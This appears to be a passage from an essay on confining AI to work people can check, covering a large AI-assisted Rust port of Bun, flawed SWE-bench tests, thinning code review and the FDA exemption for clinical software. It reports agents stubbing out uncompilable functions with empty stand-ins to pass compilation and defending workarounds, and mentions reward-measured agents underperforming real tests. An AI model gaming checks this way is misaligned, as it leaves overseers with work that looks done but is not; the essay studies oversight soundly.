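People who accept only what they understand will reject some good ideas. Suppose a good opaque output is worth 1 and a bad one costs L. If the chance that an opaque output is good is g, accepting it pays on average only when

g > L / (1 + L)

If a bad output does as much harm as a good one does good, g, the chance that an output is good, must be above 50% for the output to be worth using. If a bad output does 99 times as much harm, g must be above 99%. In a game of Go, the worst result is a lost game, and the players soon learn who won, so opaque moves are worth the risk. People cannot estimate g in work whose results nobody can judge, and a cautious rule makes most sense there when a mistake would do great harm. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that the choice depends on how much people stand to gain or lose from novel strategies, and on how likely training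 is to find helpful or harmful ones.

A developer that holds back may also fall behind competitors that don't. In the programming experiment, the agent trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but did better on thorough tests. A buyer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong agent. A rule that bound every developer would reduce this disadvantage. American law already has a version of this rule for medical software, whose exemption from regulation depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis for its advice. But someone would have to decide which tasks qualify under a general rule, and the rule would not bind developers in other countries.

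The most serious drawback of confining AI to checkable work is that much of the work people most want from advanced AI is hard to check. A government that follows an AI system's economic strategy never sees how another strategy would have turned out. Wentworth gives the example of a project with a hundred workers in which every part has to work. Even after the project fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether their own part was at fault.

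The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that experimental alignment research is far easier to evaluate than conceptual work, such as arguments about how systems more capable than today's would behave. Anthropic's automated researchers worked on the easier kind of problem, where public tests or hidden labels could score the results. Limiting AI strictly to work people can check would therefore allow it to run experiments on oversight but exclude much of the thinking needed to decide when to relax the limit.

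Some people who doubt that AI can do this work make a counting argument. Suppose that 2²⁰⁰ of all possible ten-page alignment proposals would look promising to an expert, and that only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work. A system that picked promising proposals at random would almost never pick one that works. In the formula for accepted work, q would be about 2¹⁰⁰ times as large as p. But nobody writes proposals by picking at random. The same count applies to human researchers, who sometimes write proposals that look promising because they are sound. The chance that an AI system's promising proposal works depends on whether training has taught the system to aim for sound proposals or only for promising ones, and its proposals alone may not reveal which.

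However, limits need not exclude a whole field. Even if nobody can verify that an arbitrary large program is secure, AI systems can find specific vulnerabilities, write tests and simplify code until people can follow it, and people can check each of those results. An alignment researcher could ask an AI system for counterexamples to an argument, which are quick to confirm, and still make the final judgement. It is uncertain how much this would help, because answering a series of objections can make an argument look stronger than it is.

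### Work that only looks uncheckable

A task may also look uncheckable because current models are bad at it. In one informal test, a researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from the original 2018 proposal for AI debate. In that experiment, two debaters take turns revealing six pixels of a picture of a digit, and a small image classifier judges from those pixels which digit it is. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

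Almost every attempt failed overall until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three attempts succeeded. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest programs were so far from correct that a check could hardly have distinguished between them, so someone planning to train models on such tasks in 2023 could easily have concluded that no check was possible. Once models wrote partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements separated better attempts from worse ones. On this argument, any list of checkable tasks made today is likely to be too short, and people should revise it as models improve.

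This works for the debate experiment because a published paper describes what the program should do, so a competent reader could have written the 14 requirements at any time. Better models made the check useful for training, but people could already check the task. No such list exists for a new research idea, where the hard part is knowing what a good one would contain.

As models improve, their work can also become harder to check. Saunders and colleagues' labellers, for instance, had more trouble finding flaws in stronger models' summaries. A weak model's research plan usually has flaws that any specialist can see. When models write plans that specialists find convincing, with no obvious flaws, the specialists will have to decide whether flaws are rare or only harder to see.

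## Checkability rules in practice: software tests and medical advice

Software companies and American medical regulators have used limits of this kind for years. Most companies refuse a change to a program unless it passes a set of automatic tests, and many also ask a colleague to review it. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. A person usually has to write the test, but nobody has to read the code it checks. American law exempts some medical software from regulation only if clinicians can review the basis of its advice.

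### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), Bun's creator, describes moving it from the programming language Zig to another language, Rust, in 11 days in May. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Instead, he supervised up to 64 copies at a time of an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, which cost about $165,000 at public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he is describing his employer's product.

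He chose Rust because memory mistakes kept crashing Bun. In Zig, the programmer has to remember to release each piece of memory exactly once. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) rejects ordinary code that would use memory after releasing it. The compiler checks every line without anyone reading the code, as the kernel does for formal proofs, but its rules cover only certain kinds of error. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes these rules, often because Bun is calling C or C++ libraries.

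Sumner used Bun's existing tests to check that the new program behaved like the old one. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and check Bun from the outside, so they work whatever language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms he used and he had confirmed that the agents had not skipped any.

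When Sumner asked the agents to get every component to compile, some replaced the functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins that did. Others wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

The change added 1,009,272 lines. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, a reviewer noticed that new code, which had compiled and looked plausible, would release a block of memory that another library was still going to use.

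Sumner writes that he also read "a lot of the code" himself, next to the Zig original, but he does not say how much. If a careful reader gets through 400 lines an hour, the whole change would take about 2,500 hours, and reading day and night for all 11 days would cover about a tenth of it. For most of the code, he was relying on the compiler, the tests and reviewers that were copies of the code's author and may have missed the same errors.

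### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust one. His team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

One bug involved an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false. Zig evaluates the condition in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent that the agents used is left out of the version that users receive. In one place, evaluating the condition also added a file to the list that Bun's development server keeps up to date, so the released version failed even though the debugging version worked. Someone comparing the Zig and Rust code line by line could easily have missed the difference.

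Another regression was easy to see in the code but hard to test for. The agents had set the size of a block of memory to 64, where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A comment beside the number described it as a placeholder, but evidently no test used enough files to expose the problem.

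Anthropic began using the Rust version in Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June. Willison confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy. According to Bun (2026), the first stable Rust version, 1.4, came out on 20 August. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1, published on 4 September, list 202 fixed issues, at least 14 of which were regressions in 1.4.0. One regression made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less end too early. Another broke a command for deleting a folder and its contents, which affected a database package.

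Bun does not say which of these came from the change of language. Version 1.4 also added many features, which bring bugs of their own. According to Bun, the next release fixed two more regressions, at least one of which first appeared in 1.4.1 and so did not come from the original port.

The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications, had found a memory leak in the Zig version. Running one script on both versions reproduced the leak in the old one, and nobody needed to understand the new code to make this comparison. Prisma went on to use the Rust version in production.

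So the tests established a good deal, but they had unusual advantages. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and Bun's developers had built up the tests over years. Nineteen known regressions is few for about 780,000 lines of Rust, but that counts only faults somebody noticed. To find more, Sumner's team began feeding machine-generated input to the parts of Bun that interpret files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review. This method finds crashes well but is less useful when a program runs smoothly and gives the wrong answer.

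### Tests that are themselves wrong

Passing a test is good evidence only if the test is correct. In 2026, OpenAI audited two well-known sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In each task, a model has to change a real software project and is judged by whether its code passes the tests.

People had reviewed all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. According to the blog Useful Machines, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in the tests or problem description of 82 of them (59.4%). The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because the audit concentrated on tasks that a strong model often failed. But even if every other task were sound, 16%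 of the set would be faulty.

Some of the tests rejected programs that worked, which can happen when tests are written with one solution in mind. Suppose a model has to fix a bug report by adding a warning for missing files, and the project's own programmers put theirs in a function called "warn_missing". If the test calls that function by name, a model that chose another name will fail even though its warning works. A model that saw the original solution during training may pass by reproducing the name. OpenAI was also worried about such memorization, since the tasks come from public projects that AI developers use as training data.

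OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some tasks were too strict, others were too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the set because some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied solutions may have worked, but passing the tests no longer showed that a model could solve the problem.

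These audits count against the argument that people can judge a specification once and then apply it to any number of outputs. People had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least one in six of them was faulty. A programmer whose test rejects a good program will usually investigate and fix the test. Nobody does that for each rejection during training, so a faulty test does the same harm there as a faulty answer key.

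Bun's tests were less exposed to this problem. They checked the program's external behaviour, which the new version was meant to reproduce exactly, so tests written for the old version still checked for the right results.

### When output doubles and reviewers do not

Tests cover faults that somebody thought of, and companies rely on colleagues' reviews to find others. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before merging it into the product.

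He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI does not explain all of this rise. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and got a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Even that figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

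Review changed more than the target revealed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. If the table's starting share of 11% also holds for early 2025, the number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32% ÷ 11%).

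No sudden drop in quality followed. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes from the same author. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects, as well as outages and code that is hard to maintain. AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Reviewers had more code than they could read, but they apparently weren't approving AI code without scrutiny.

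The company gave its staff unlimited AI tools and pushed staff to use them, so other companies may see smaller changes. Results from public projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a share that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% before such agents existed to below 30%.

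*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open projects, found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. This may seem surprising, because a newcomer is less likely to notice when an AI tool has misunderstood the project.

### The exemption for medical software

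In American law, software intended to diagnose or treat disease generally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Makers of many devices need the agency's permission before they can sell them. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets out conditions, which the FDA counts as four. The software must meet all of them:

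1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
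4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that its maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

For software that qualifies, the clinician's judgement largely replaces the regulator's. In September 2022, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets the conditions. It recommended that makers meet the condition on independent review by describing in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they are based on, which patients the software is meant for, and which relevant facts about a patient are missing.

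Software that warns a doctor that a new prescription may interact badly with a drug the patient already takes is exempt, because the doctor can look up the interaction and decide whether it matters. An alarm that analyses a patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is not exempt. The FDA reasoned that a clinician facing an emergency has too little time to review the basis of the alarm and may simply act on it. It cited *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

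The agency replaced this guidance in January 2026, but the conditions in the statute stayed the same. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally fell outside the exemption. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change is sensible in one way, because adding bad options to a list helps nobody. But a doctor choosing from a list has to make some comparison, while a doctor given a single recommendation can accept it as it stands, so more now depends on the doctor's willingness to question it.

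Under the statute, the exemption depends on what the software makes possible and what its maker intends. No one has to find out whether clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation, or what share of wrong recommendations they accept when they do. The exemption guarantees clinicians an opportunity to check the advice, but it is not checkable in the sense used so far unless the error rate of their checking is known.

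### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

Experiments can measure that rate by giving clinicians advice that the researchers know to be wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from a language model alongside their usual sources. The researchers gave one group sound recommendations and the other group recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

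The doctors with sound advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with faulty advice averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The doctors averaged more than 12 minutes per case and had been taught to be wary, which is better preparation than most clinicians get.

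The trial was small, and it compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so it can't show whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. An earlier, larger American experiment, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, made that comparison. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points.

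Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction, meant to explain it by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. For the biased models, the maps highlighted areas irrelevant to the illness, so an attentive clinician could have noticed a problem. Even with the maps, accuracy with the biased predictions was 9.1 points lower than without AI. This was 2.3 points better than with the biased predictions alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

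This is the closest evidence on what a right to review the basis achieves, though it is not an exact match. Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition of the exemption, so a product like Jabbour's would be a regulated device. A heat map is also a poor explanation, since it shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why. A recommendation that cites a guideline and the patient's own test results should be easier to check. Both experiments used written cases, whereas a doctor with a real patient can ask another question or order another test. Still, the clinicians in both experiments had the facts of the case in front of them, and many accepted the wrong answer.

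### What each kind of check needs from people

A software test applies the same standard to the ten-thousandth change as to the first, whether or not anyone understands the code, whereas a clinician's judgment of a program's advice depends on training, on how many patients are waiting and on how often the program has been right before. If the advice is right 98 times out of 100, a doctor who reviews it carefully will usually find nothing wrong, and it's hard to keep looking for errors that rare.

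Unlike a test, a reviewer can notice a fault that nobody anticipated. For example, a doctor may realise that a patient cannot use a recommended drug because they live alone and cannot inject it themselves. A test of the software would check for that only if somebody had thought of it beforehand. Similarly, a person reading the Rust code would have noticed the comment about the stand-in.

The software company used both automatic checks and human review, so its records show what happened to each as the number of changes grew. Automatic checks can run on every change, however many there are, but human review became rarer and less thorough, although it was still allowed. Medicine could face the same pressure if hospitals use AI advice to see more patients per doctor.

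Medicine has fewer tests to rely on because the right answer for a patient often emerges late or never. But makers of medical software could plant wrong recommendations in simulated cases and measure what share clinicians accept, just as developers can test their graders with planted errors. About 100 independent judgements of wrong recommendations would be enough to estimate that share to within ten percentage points. The FDA could ask for this figure along with the description of the software's method. The figure would mean little, though, if the clinicians had more time per case than they would on a working ward.
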